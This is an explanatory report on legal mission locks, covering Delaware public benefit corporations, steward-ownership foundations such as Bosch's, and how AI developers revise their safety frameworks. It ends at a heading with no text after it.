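# Public benefit charters and steward-ownership foundations as locks on corporate missions

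## What locks a company's mission, and who can undo it

A mission lock is a legal arrangement that makes a company's stated purpose hard for later owners or managers to change. Founders often build one when they plan for their retirement or death. Some write a public benefit into the company's charter, its founding legal document. Others give the controlling votes to a foundation or trust that must serve the purpose. The German engineering group Bosch, the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the American clothing company Patagonia and the publisher of the Guardian newspaper all have a controlling body of this kind, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have each built a variant.

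A founder's promise to pursue a purpose needs a lock because ordinary company law lets whoever later holds most of the votes replace the directors and amend the charter.

### Votes, directors and the charter

A share normally carries an economic right and a voting right. The economic right entitles the shareholder to a portion of any dividend, and of the proceeds if someone buys the company. Shareholders use their votes to elect a board of directors, which oversees the managers and makes the largest decisions.

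Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its rules are a useful model. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. The same law normally also allows holders of a majority of the voting shares to remove a director between elections, with or without cause.

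To change the charter, the board must first adopt a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. The Delaware Code expressly allows an amendment to change a corporation's purposes. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text on this rule, compares the charter to a constitution rather than a "forever" contract, and notes that shareholders cannot start an amendment without the board.

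That veto protects the mission only if shareholders cannot easily replace the directors. Suppose an investor buys 51% of the votes in a company whose charter commits it to affordable medicines. The investor removes the directors, elects replacements who propose deleting the commitment, and votes for the proposal. No regulator, customer or founder has to consent.

Founders can use the charter to make the mission harder to undo. If the charter divides the board into three groups with staggered terms, shareholders can normally remove directors only for cause, and a new majority owner may need two annual elections to take over the board. A supermajority clause requires more than a bare majority, such as two thirds, and repealing the clause takes the same vote. The charter can also give one class of shares its own right to elect certain directors. Only that class can then remove those directors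 without cause, and an amendment that harms the class's special rights needs its separate approval.

A clause requiring a supermajority for charter amendments may not apply to a conversion or merger, depending on its wording. In a case before Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery, a company's charter required two thirds of the votes for amendments, but its board proposed converting it into a Nevada corporation, which requires only a majority under the Delaware statute. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so that majority was almost certain. A founder who wants a supermajority clause to hold therefore has to consider conversions and mergers as well as amendments.

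The charter can also separate voting rights from economic ownership. According to a Delaware court ruling, Class B common shares in the media company Fox Corporation carry one vote each, while Class A common shares carry none except where the charter or the statute requires it. Investors can therefore own a large part of such a company and have almost no say in it. A family can use this structure to keep control, so founders who want to protect a purpose must also decide who may hold the voting shares and whether the holder can ever sell them.

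### Steward-ownership

Steward-ownership is meant to settle both who controls a company and what its profits are for. *Steward Ownership*, published by the Purpose Foundation, a German nonprofit that coined the term in 2015, defines it by two principles. The first is that control stays with stewards, people connected to the company and its mission, who can pass it on but cannot sell it or leave it to their heirs. The second is that profits serve the company's purpose. Stewards can draw a market salary, but they cannot take the company's accumulated value for themselves. The company reinvests its profits, donates them, or pays them to outside investors whose claims are capped. The rule that keeps accumulated value out of private owners' hands is called an asset lock.

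*Beyond Ownership As Usual*, by Manelli, Pek and colleagues, describes the same idea as a separation of control rights from economic rights, combined with an asset lock on the company's resources. In its comparison, ordinary corporations lack both features, and so do benefit corporations, which write a social purpose into their legal form. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance a public benefit against shareholders' returns, can therefore have a purpose in its charter and entirely conventional owners.

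Most countries have no special legal form for steward-ownership, so founders adapt existing ones. One is the enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation. A foundation has assets, a purpose and a board, but no owners. An enterprise foundation controls a company, and the foundation's board casts the votes that shareholders would otherwise cast. Denmark has about 1,400 enterprise foundations, according to research cited by Manelli and colleagues.

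American founders more often use a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so the person who sets it up must appoint someone else to monitor the trustees. Cools and Bueken note in *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures* that the model trust law in many American states allows such trusts only for a limited time. Delaware allows them to last forever, and Oregon has a statute written for trusts that own businesses.

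The Purpose Foundation campaigns for this model, and its founders also run funds that invest in steward-owned companies. Cools and Bueken are more wary. If a company's managers in effect choose the foundation's directors, and the foundation votes the company's shares, the managers answer to themselves. Neither shareholders nor a hostile bidder can then remove managers who have become bad at their jobs. The structure can also protect a purpose that isn't social. Triodos, a Dutch bank sympathetic to the model, concedes that the luxury watchmaker Rolex is steward-owned too.

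### Five questions about any lock

A structure's label is a poor guide to how well it protects a company's mission. Two companies can both have a "foundation owner" and still differ greatly in what a determined majority could do to them. Five questions help identify these differences.

1. What does the arrangement lock: a purpose, a voting right or a specific rule? A clause on "public health" locks a purpose. A share that always elects three directors locks a voting right, and leaves those directors free to decide what the purpose requires. A ban on selling tobacco locks a rule.

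2. Who can amend it, and by what vote? The answer may be a majority of shareholders, a supermajority, the stewards alone, a state authority or a court. A lock that the stewards can open by themselves gives protection against buyers and none against the stewards.

3. Who chooses the stewards? At the Dutch chocolate company Tony's Chocolonely, Cools and Bueken report, the company's supervisory board picked the first "mission guardians" of a protective foundation, and the sitting guardians appoint their successors. Such a body is hard for an outsider to capture. It is equally hard to correct if it loses interest.

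4. Who has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court? A foundation has no owners to sue its board and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue its trustees. Customers and the general public usually have no claim of their own, however directly the purpose concerns them.

5. Who pays when the mission costs money? The loss may fall on investors, on employees, or on a charity that lives off the company's dividends. Whoever bears it has a reason to press for change, and need not have a vote to do so. Cools and Bueken warn that investors without voting rights can still use their economic weight to push stewards away from the purpose.

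### Five ways to lose a mission

The most visible way to undo a mission lock is formal repeal, in which the people with the power to amend the charter use that power to remove the lock. Repeal at least leaves a trace, since the company has to follow a procedure and file a new text. A supermajority requirement or an outside veto guards against repeal, which tends to be the first threat that founders consider when they think about mission locks.

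Directors can change a company's mission without amending its charter, by reinterpreting it. For example, the charter of an invented company, Marlow Filters, commits it to bringing safe water to people who lack it. Under its founder, the company sells four in five of its filters at cost to villages without piped water. After the founder retires, the next directors start selling to hotels in cities with unreliable tap water. They reason that hotel guests lack safe water too, and that the profit will pay for more village work later. Ten years on, one filter in fifty goes to a village. The charter's wording hasn't changed, shareholders haven't voted on anything, and a court would struggle to find a breach.

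This is mission drift, the movement of a company's conduct away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording changes. If Marlow Filters' charter had required it to sell at least half its filters at cost to households without piped water, anyone with the sales figures could have shown the breach in the first year. But the company would also have had to follow that rule after water mains reached the villages, or after some better technology made filters pointless. Exact wording therefore carries the risk that the rule will stop making sense when the founder is no longer there to revise it.

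A company can also lose its mission when its stewards change. Cools and Bueken say the main causes of drift include the replacement of directors by people with other priorities, new investors who want higher returns, and insiders who get carried away by the prospect of profit. In that case the new stewards have the same formal powers as the old ones but don't want to use them, so the rules for appointing stewards may matter more than the statement of purpose.

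The fourth route is a sale of the business. Whoever buys the controlling shares gains the power to amend the charter, and a buyer can also take only the brand and the factories, leaving the old company and its charter behind, so a lock has to cover sales explicitly. At Tony's Chocolonely, the foundation holds a golden share, which gives it a veto over certain decisions, but a Dutch organisation that promotes steward-ownership argues that the foundation cannot stop a sale of the company.

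Mission locks are hardest to maintain when a company is in financial distress, because a company that fails can no longer pursue its mission. Cools and Bueken explain that the charter of the Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owns the German optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott, forbids the foundation to sell shares in either company, bring in outside investors or give up sole control. The ban does not apply if a sale or new capital becomes necessary to avert a threat to a company's existence. This exception is sensible and perhaps unavoidable, but it makes the strength of the ban depend on who judges whether the threat is real.

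### Why AI developers raise the question

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when those capabilities appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that many of these promises have an if-then form, in which a model that reaches a set level of capability triggers a set response. The strictest are red lines, which are commitments not to train or release a system under stated conditions. These are the most specific safety promises the developers make, but they are company policy, so a developer can revise them without the shareholder vote that a charter amendment would need.

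In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a safety pledge that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls version 3.0, which removed the pledge, the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the safeguards the old text called for might be impossible for one company to build alone. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead".

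These are serious reasons, and the company had always described the policy as voluntary and open to revision. But the promise had become burdensome and the company could release itself from it, which is the situation a mission lock exists to withstand. Anthropic's charter did not prevent the company from dropping the pledge. Anthropic (2026), in a report on its public benefit, states the charter's purpose as the responsible development and upkeep of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and a person could use those words to defend either keeping the pledge or dropping it. Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy since then, the latest in force from July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

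Other developers revise their frameworks too, often with less explanation. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A reader who relied on the developer's own account of a revision would have missed or only partly understood 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more lenient count. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds that a company may tighten its internal practice while it simplifies the public document. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its framework since version 2.2.

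The law has begun to regulate how developers revise their frameworks, but a developer that complies can still weaken a commitment. Zhu describes a California statute that requires a large developer to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days of materially modifying its framework. Zhu also describes a European code of practice whose signatories must send each update to the EU's AI Office.

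A company can also become stricter than it was before. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, nine months after the company gave up its written pledge. Anthropic made both decisions itself, and it can decide for itself when to resume.

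## Delaware public benefit corporations: a purpose that a majority vote can remove

Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each has added another controlling body to the basic form. In most respects a PBC is an ordinary for-profit company, which can pay dividends and list its shares on a stock exchange. Delaware created the form in 2013. In January 2021, Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog on public companies, counted only three publicly traded PBCs. By 2026, according to the law firm Weil, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs were publicly traded or planned to be soon.

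### What directors must do

The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. A PBC's charter must identify the company as a PBC in its heading and name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Its examples include artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects.

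The statute sets no minimum size for the public benefit and no procedure for approving it, so a company can choose a benefit that its normal sales already produce. The software company Veeva, for instance, chose to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs.

Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. It assigns these no weights or order of priority, so a board could say it had balanced them whether it gave up a tenth of the company's profit for the public benefit or none.

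The same section protects directors. They owe no duty to anyone based on that person's interest in the public benefit. A director's balancing decision satisfies their duties to the shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director interested, so a director with a large holding can decide between the share price and the public benefit and still count as disinterested.

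Directors also rarely risk paying damages. Delaware lets a charter exempt them from damages for many breaches of duty, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, a failure to balance is neither disloyalty nor bad faith if there was no conflict of interest. A charter can reverse that default, so a founder who wants directors to take the balancing duty seriously could use the charter to make neglecting it count as disloyalty.

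At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement about the public benefit. The statement gives the objectives the board has set, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. Only shareholders have to receive the statement, but the charter or bylaws can require the company to make it public, issue it every year, or use an outside standard or certification.

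Under Section 367, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Listing therefore makes suits easier to bring when a company is worth more than $100 million. At a company worth $50 billion, plaintiffs need $1 billion of stock if it is private, but only $2 million, or 0.004% of the company, if it is listed.

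Suppose Marlow Filters, the invented company that drifts from serving villages to serving hotels, is a private PBC whose charter names safe water as its public benefit. The villagers cannot sue, and neither can the retired founder if the founder has sold the shares. An investor with 2% of the shares can sue, but must show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. The suit would probably fail if the directors had commissioned a study of the hotel market and discussed the consequences for the villages.

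### The first court ruling

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) notes that no court had directly addressed the duties of a PBC's directors until July 2026. The Delaware Court of Chancery then did so in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students so that more of them can attend American universities.

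The facts come from Glover and Korn (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and it had tried and failed to raise money by selling shares. One day before the deadline, two investment funds offered $20 million of new financing. They had already lent MPower about $109 million and held 25.5% of its common stock. In return, they wanted the option to convert those loans into shares at $2.04 each, which the final terms raised to $2.25.

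MPower had priced its shares at $15.50 in a 2021 financing round. At that price, $109 million would have bought about 7 million shares, but at $2.25 it would buy about 48 million, raising the two funds' stake from a quarter of the company to about 85%.

A committee of three independent directors hired its own advisers and looked for alternatives. Holders of more than half of MPower's stock objected to the deal in writing and demanded a vote. The chief executive and the company's lawyers also recommended a vote, but the committee approved the deal in March without one. Shareholders with roughly 30% of the company then sued the committee for breach of duty and the funds for aiding the breach.

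Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, which dates from a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control of it must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Cook held that this duty cannot bind the directors of a PBC, because the statute requires them to weigh other interests as well.

Cook then applied the statutory protection. The plaintiffs had conceded that they could not show gross negligence in how the committee informed itself, and that all three of its members were disinterested. For the test of sound judgement, Cook used the standard for corporate waste, which a plaintiff can meet only if the company got nothing in exchange. MPower had got money it urgently needed. Since the directors had satisfied their duties, the funds could not have aided a breach.

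The plaintiffs in this case wanted a better deal for their shares. None asked the court to protect students' access to loans, so the ruling leaves open what would happen to a board that neglected its public benefit. Cook also did not find that the committee had balanced the three interests. The plaintiffs argued that it hadn't, but they raised the point late and without specific allegations.

Future plaintiffs still have a few possible arguments. Cook suggested that directors must inform themselves about all three interests, and noted that the plaintiffs could have asked for the company's internal records before suing. In another case, those records might show that a board never discussed the public benefit. Cook also left open whether courts reviewing a sale of control should ask if the directors' balancing of the interests fell outside a reasonable range. That test would be stricter than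 waste, although Cook wrote that this complaint would almost certainly have failed it too. A higher court may also take a different view.

Glover and Korn, lawyers at a firm that advises companies, recommend that directors prepare for such a challenge by creating a record that shows they considered and balanced each interest. They add that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal references to each interest. But a board could carefully discuss the company's public benefit, give it very little weight, and still have a good record.

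### Willing and unwilling directors

The form is most useful to directors who already want to protect the mission. Suppose the board of Marlow Filters decides to sell the company. A hotel supplier offers $100 million, and a firm that would keep serving the villages offers $90 million. Directors of an ordinary corporation who took the lower offer would risk a lawsuit they might well lose. Directors of a PBC can weigh the villages' interests against the extra $10 million, and after the MPower ruling a shareholder would struggle to overturn their choice.

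Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, made a broader case for the PBC. According to Cooley PubCo, he argued in 2014 that it is hard for directors to "do the right thing" while they are accountable only to shareholders. Appeals to their conscience don't solve that problem, but the PBC changes their legal duty. In Strine's view, this puts "some actual power" behind the idea that companies should also serve workers, customers and society.

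But Strine's emphasis on accountability also points to the form's main weakness, which is that only shareholders can elect a PBC's directors or sue them over the balance they strike. When Veeva asked its shareholders to approve a conversion into a PBC, it assured them in its *Proxy Statement* (2020) that they would keep all their existing governance rights. They would still elect the board and vote on mergers and charter amendments, and they could still sell their shares to a hostile bidder. The hotel supplier that Marlow's board turned away could therefore make its offer directly to the shareholders. If enough of them accepted, the supplier could replace the board.

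Unwilling directors are a harder problem. The law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote in *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that PBC directors "can and must" balance the three interests. The ruling strongly supports "can", but it is much less clear who would enforce "must". The people who gain from the mission cannot sue to enforce it, and most investors who can would be suing to lower their own returns. An investor that cares about the mission, such as a charitable fund, might sue if it held enough shares and could get past the protections for directors.

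### The vote to leave

A majority that finds the public benefit inconvenient also has a simpler option than neglecting it, which is to delete it from the charter.

Delaware originally made it hard for a company to become a PBC or to stop being one. Under the 2013 law, holders of 90% of the outstanding shares had to approve an ordinary corporation's conversion into a PBC. Shareholders who objected had appraisal rights, which let them demand payment for their shares at a value set by a court. Legislators cut the required vote to two thirds in 2015. Leaving the form also took a two-thirds vote until 2020, when legislators abolished both special votes and the appraisal right. A company can now drop its public benefit through an ordinary charter amendment, which a majority of the outstanding voting stock can approve unless the charter requires more.

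The easier exit makes the form less risky for investors and founders to try, but it also gives less assurance to anyone who relies on the company's purpose.

These thresholds count all outstanding shares, including those whose owners don't vote, so meeting them takes a higher percentage of the votes cast. If holders of 70% of the shares vote, a majority of all shares is just over 71% of the votes cast (50 out of 70), and two thirds is about 95% (66.7 out of 70).

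| Shares voting | Votes cast that must be in favour: majority rule | Two-thirds rule | 90% rule (entry only, 2013–2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71.4% | 95.2% | impossible |
| 80% | 62.5% | 83.3% | impossible |
| 90% | 55.6% | 74.1% | 100% |
| 100% | just over 50% | 66.7% | 90% |

At 70% turnout, opponents of an amendment need 20% of all shares to defeat it under the majority rule, but just over 3.3% under the two-thirds rule. The 2020 change therefore made a small group of committed shareholders much less powerful in a company with many passive owners.

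Passive owners are little help in a private company with a few large investors, because nearly all of those investors vote. At MPower, for example, the funds will hold about 85% of the votes if they convert their loans and the new shares carry ordinary votes. That is enough to remove the company's public benefit even under the old rule. The deal also gives the funds a combined seven board seats and a veto over charter amendments. MPower's directors used their freedom under the PBC statute to approve a deal that could give two lenders the power to end the company's PBC status.

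A founder can restore the old threshold with a charter clause that requires, say, two thirds of the outstanding votes to amend the company's PBC status, named benefit or balancing duty. Repealing this clause, like any supermajority clause, would take the same vote. If the founder also wants yearly public reports or stricter liability for directors, the clause should cover those provisions too, or a bare majority could delete them. It should also apply to mergers, conversions and sales of the business, because a majority could otherwise use one of them to avoid the higher vote.

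A high threshold also has drawbacks. At 70% turnout, holders of a few percent of the shares could block a sensible update to an outdated purpose, or demand something in return for their support. And a supermajority requirement protects the purpose only while enough shareholders want to keep it.

### Veeva, xAI and Allbirds

Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became a PBC on 1 February 2021. Veeva (2021) called itself the first publicly traded company to convert and reported that 99% of voting shareholders supported the change. Its founder and chief executive, Peter Gassner, was its largest shareholder.

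The conversion needed only a majority of the outstanding voting power. According to Cooley PubCo, the company had roughly 136 million Class A shares with one vote each and 15 million Class B shares with ten. The Class B shares were about a tenth of the stock but had 150 million of the 286 million votes, or 52%, so their holders could have passed the amendment alone. They did not need to, because even if every vote against came from Class A, only about 2% of that class would have opposed the change at full turnout.

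Before the vote, Veeva warned investors in its proxy statement of modest extra reporting costs and possible lawsuits. But it argued that balancing shareholders' interests with others would not require any action that failed to maximise long-term shareholder value, and said it was hard to imagine those interests diverging over the long term. The vote is good evidence that investors will accept a public benefit on those terms, but little evidence of how they would vote if the benefit became expensive.

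At the same meeting, Veeva also asked shareholders to end its staggered board, so that every director would stand for election each year. That amendment needed two thirds of the outstanding votes, while adopting a public purpose needed only a majority. Veeva's charter thus protected the directors' terms more strongly than Delaware law protects a PBC's mission.

Elon Musk incorporated his AI company xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada's version of the law, and the company dropped that status within about a year. The Decoder quotes xAI's purpose as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's, since they required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a published report.

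xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report based on Nevada secretary of state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and the news came out only the following year. The stricter reporting rules applied only while the company chose to keep the status, so dropping it removed both its public benefit purpose and its duty to report.

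The shoe company Allbirds, whose charter named environmental conservation as its public benefit, had a stronger lock than Delaware's default. Removing its PBC status required two thirds of all outstanding voting power. The statute no longer contains that threshold, so it must have come from the company's charter.

By early 2026 Allbirds' shoe business was losing money, and in March the company agreed to sell it, together with the Allbirds name. The remaining company would take a new name, look for opportunities in computing infrastructure, and borrow up to $50 million from an institutional investor through notes convertible into shares. In its proxy statement, Allbirds said the new business would be "less focused" on environmental conservation and asked shareholders to remove its PBC status. The board's listed reasons included the future strategy and the effect of PBC status on financing,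 but not any effect on the environment.

Shareholders voted on the sale and the amendment at the same meeting on 3 June 2026. Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026) records 26,898,660 votes for the amendment, 28,038 against and 8,315 abstentions, so about 99.9% of the votes cast for or against favoured removing the purpose. The vote for the sale was almost identical. By then the purpose had little left to protect, because the shoes and the brand were going to a buyer whether or not the charter changed. Holders of just over a third of the voting power could still have defeated the amendment by not voting.

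## Bosch: dividends to a foundation, votes to a separate body

Allbirds' shareholders had the votes to delete its public benefit and, because they also owned the economic rights, a financial reason to do it. Bosch, which makes car parts, power tools, household appliances and heating systems, reports that it had about 413,000 employees and sales of €91 billion in 2025. Unlike Allbirds, it separates votes from economic rights almost completely. A charity owns nearly all the capital of the parent company but has no votes. Nearly all the votes belong to a small partnership that owns almost no capital.

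### Where the money and the votes go

The parent company, Robert Bosch GmbH, is a private limited company. A charity holds 94% of its capital, according to both Bosch (2024) and Bosch (2026).

| Holder | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Bosch Stiftung, the main charity | about 94% | none |
| ERBO II, a charity set up by the founder's descendants | about 5% | none |
| Robert Bosch GmbH itself | about 1% | none |
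| Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, the partnership | 0.01% | about 93% |
| The founder's descendants | 0.001% | about 7% |

Robert Bosch's descendants used to own about 7.4% of the capital. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020), they decided in December 2020 to give almost all of it to two charitable bodies. They kept 0.001%, which still carries about 7% of the votes.

"Stiftung" means "foundation" in German, but the Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a limited company with a charitable purpose. Kögel, a lawyer, and Berg, then a managing director of the Stiftung, explain its structure in *Die Unternehmensverfassung des Hauses Bosch als Grundmodell der Doppelstiftung* (2011). Nine people from the family, business and public life hold the Stiftung's shares in trust. When their terms end, they must pass the shares to chosen successors for a fixed €1,000, so they cannot profit from the billions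 the charity owns.

If Bosch pays €1 in dividends in proportion to shareholders' capital, and nothing on its own shares, about 95 cents goes to the Stiftung, 5 cents to ERBO II and a hundredth of a cent to the Industrietreuhand. The real split may differ a little, because in 2011 the company's articles gave the family's shares a preferred dividend. The Stiftung spends its share on purposes such as health, education, science and international understanding.

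The Stiftung has no vote on how much Bosch pays out. In 2009 it received €66.9 million, slightly more than in each of the previous two years, even though Bosch made an operating loss of €1.2 billion and had to draw on its reserves. Steady payments help a charity plan its grants. The separate voting body decides how much profit stays in the business, which Kögel and Berg regard as an advantage of the model. German law generally requires a charity to spend its income within two years, while a manufacturer needs to build up reserves. Profit that Bosch keeps never becomes the charity's income, so the company can reinvest it.

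A rival that bought the Stiftung's shares would own 94% of Bosch's capital but have no say in running the company. The Stiftung would need shareholders' approval to sell enough shares to lose its majority. If the rival bought the Industrietreuhand's stake instead, it would control the company but have a claim to almost none of the profit. Kögel and Berg conclude that neither body could realistically sell its stake alone, so a takeover would need both to cooperate.

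The Industrietreuhand may have the power to change the arrangement. Under German law, shareholders with three quarters of the votes cast can amend a limited company's articles unless the articles require more, and the Industrietreuhand has 93% of the votes. The family's 7% is too small to block an ordinary amendment, though the Industrietreuhand would normally need another shareholder's consent to remove that shareholder's special rights.

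### A partnership that chooses its own members

In 2011, according to Kögel and Berg, the Industrietreuhand had two partners with personal liability and eight limited partners, who had each paid in €6,000. When a partner leaves, the partners elect a successor by majority vote. Neither the Stiftung nor Bosch's employees can vote in that election.

Some partners come from other companies. In March 2026 Gerd Chrzanowski left because the business of the Schwarz Group, the retailer he manages, increasingly overlapped with Bosch's. Bosch announced that Alexander Birken, who chairs the supervisory board of the retailer Otto, would replace him.

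Other partners run Bosch itself. Stefan Hartung was a partner while he was chief executive, and Bosch noted that his successor, Christian Fischer, was already a limited partner while deputy chief executive. The managing partner, Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, chairs Bosch's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The chief executive and the chair of the board that oversees him have therefore belonged to the same partnership, whose members choose who joins.

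According to Bosch, the founder's will requires the Industrietreuhand to make sure the company survives long term and, above all, stays financially independent. That instruction is broad, and few outsiders can enforce it. Kögel and Berg explain that Robert Bosch avoided the legal form of a foundation because he did not want his life's work under state supervision. The Stiftung and the family could ask a court to set aside an unlawful shareholder resolution, but a Bosch worker could not sue the partners for misreading the founder's wishes.

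German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of a company as large as Bosch. But the chair can cast a second vote to break a tie, and Bosch's chair is the Industrietreuhand's managing partner.

### The founder's wishes and the tax rules

Robert Bosch founded the company as a workshop in 1886 and began planning for its future without him decades before he died. In 1921 he set up a company to manage his assets and chose seven men he trusted as its shareholders, and in 1935 he wrote guidelines for them. After his death in 1942 they acted as his executors, with thirty years to find a structure that would serve both his business and his charitable aims. According to Stewards, a website about steward-ownership, his will outlined three possible structures and left the choice to the executors.

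They made that choice between 1962 and 1964. The asset company bought shares in Bosch from the founder's heirs, who accepted a moderate price and used most of the money to set up foundations of their own. The purchase raised the company's stake from 22.5% to about 86%. It gave up the votes on the shares it bought, and the executors handed control of the business to a new company, the forerunner of the Industrietreuhand. The asset company took the name Robert Bosch Stiftung in 1969.

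Tax law influenced the split. At the time, the tax authorities treated a charity with more than 25% of a company's votes as running a business, so the Stiftung would have had to pay tax on its dividends. Some legal scholars have criticised structures like Bosch's as an abuse of the tax rules. Kögel and Berg reject this and argue that tax was not the main motive, although they describe the 25% rule as decisive for the design.

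The tax rules still give the Stiftung a reason to stay out of Bosch's affairs. Kögel and Berg warn that a charity can lose the tax exemption on its dividends if it has substantial influence over a company's day-to-day management. The Stiftung has also presented its distance from the business as a benefit. Its publication *The Bosch Constitution* quotes Hans Merkle, who ran Bosch in 1972, on working for the common good "without thereby questioning the company's own business practices as such".

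The structure protects only some of what Robert Bosch cared about. In the 1935 guidelines, which the company quotes in its history magazine, he wanted his charitable money to relieve hardship and strengthen people's morals, health and minds. The Stiftung's right to dividends protects that aim, and the Industrietreuhand's votes protect the company's independence.

He was also known for how he treated his staff. He introduced the eight-hour day in 1906, paid comparatively high wages and set up a company pension scheme in 1929. Stewards recounts that on his 80th birthday he asked his employees to carry on in the same spirit "for the sake of each and every associate", though no shares or votes depend on honouring that request.

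### Job cuts, diesel software and outside capital

The job cuts of 2024 to 2026 show how much this omission matters. In 2024 Hartung said that Bosch had already announced about 7,000 cuts and might need more, according to the news agency TASS. He expected profit of at most 4% of sales that year, down from 5% the year before, against a target of 7% for 2026. The plans then grew to about 22,000 job cuts in the German car-parts business by 2030, plus roughly 2,400 at the household appliance subsidiary, according to *Bosch Extends CEO Stefan Hartung’s Contract During Restructuring Drive*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

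In October 2026 Bosch announced plans to cut 900 jobs in Nuremberg by the end of 2029, about half the workforce at a plant that mainly makes parts for combustion engines. The union IG Metall warned that the plant might close after that (Evertiq, *Bosch to cut 900 jobs at Nuremberg plant*, 2026).

Frank Sell heads the works council in Bosch's car-parts business, the elected body that represents its employees. In Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bosch-Betriebsrat* (2026), he described "so much anger and so much frustration" among the staff. He also called on the German government and the European Union to protect the industry from Chinese competition, according to trend's *Bosch-Betriebsrat warnt vor noch mehr Jobverlust* (2026).

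The ownership structure permitted these cuts and may have added to the pressure for them. A listed company can sell new shares to pay for a difficult transition, but Bosch has to rely on profits, reserves, borrowing and sales of parts of the business if it wants to keep its ownership intact. According to Bosch's *Focus on promising markets* (2026), Fischer said the goal of the reorganisation he announced in October 2026 was to raise profitability so that Bosch could keep funding new technology from its own resources. Independence and job security can therefore conflict, and the Industrietreuhand's stated task gives priority to independence. Outside shareholders might still have demanded deeper cuts, or larger dividends at the same time.

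Bosch's ownership structure had no visible bearing on its part in the diesel emissions affair. Carmakers had used engine software that limited pollution during official tests but let it rise on the road, and Bosch supplied engine control units and software to several of them. In May 2019 the Stuttgart public prosecutor's office fined Bosch €90 million for negligently failing in its duty of supervision. The structure is unlikely to explain Bosch's involvement, since Volkswagen, a publicly traded company, was at the centre of the affair, but it did not prevent that involvement either. The Stiftung's purposes include public health, but it had no vote in Bosch, whose software helped cars pollute more than the rules allowed.

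The structure has had a clearer effect on decisions about outside capital. MNI (2024) reported that in May 2024 Hartung discussed listing parts of the business on the stock exchange but ruled out listing the whole group. Listing the parent would bring outside investors into the arrangement the executors built and could give those investors votes, whereas listing a subsidiary, even a large one, would leave the parent's shares and votes unchanged.

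That option may become easier to use. Under the 2026 reorganisation, about 62,500 employees in Germany will move from the parent to new subsidiaries, most of them in the car-parts business. That business had sales of €55.8 billion in 2025, about 60% of the group's total. The parent will keep little more than headquarters and central research, with just over 3,000 people. Bosch plans to wholly own the new subsidiaries and says they will all remain part of the group. It also says the new structure will create opportunities for "strategic partnerships" in the car-parts business. The split between votes and capital applies to the parent's shares, so it would not by itself stop managers from selling part of a subsidiary.

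### Long-term investment and a closed circle

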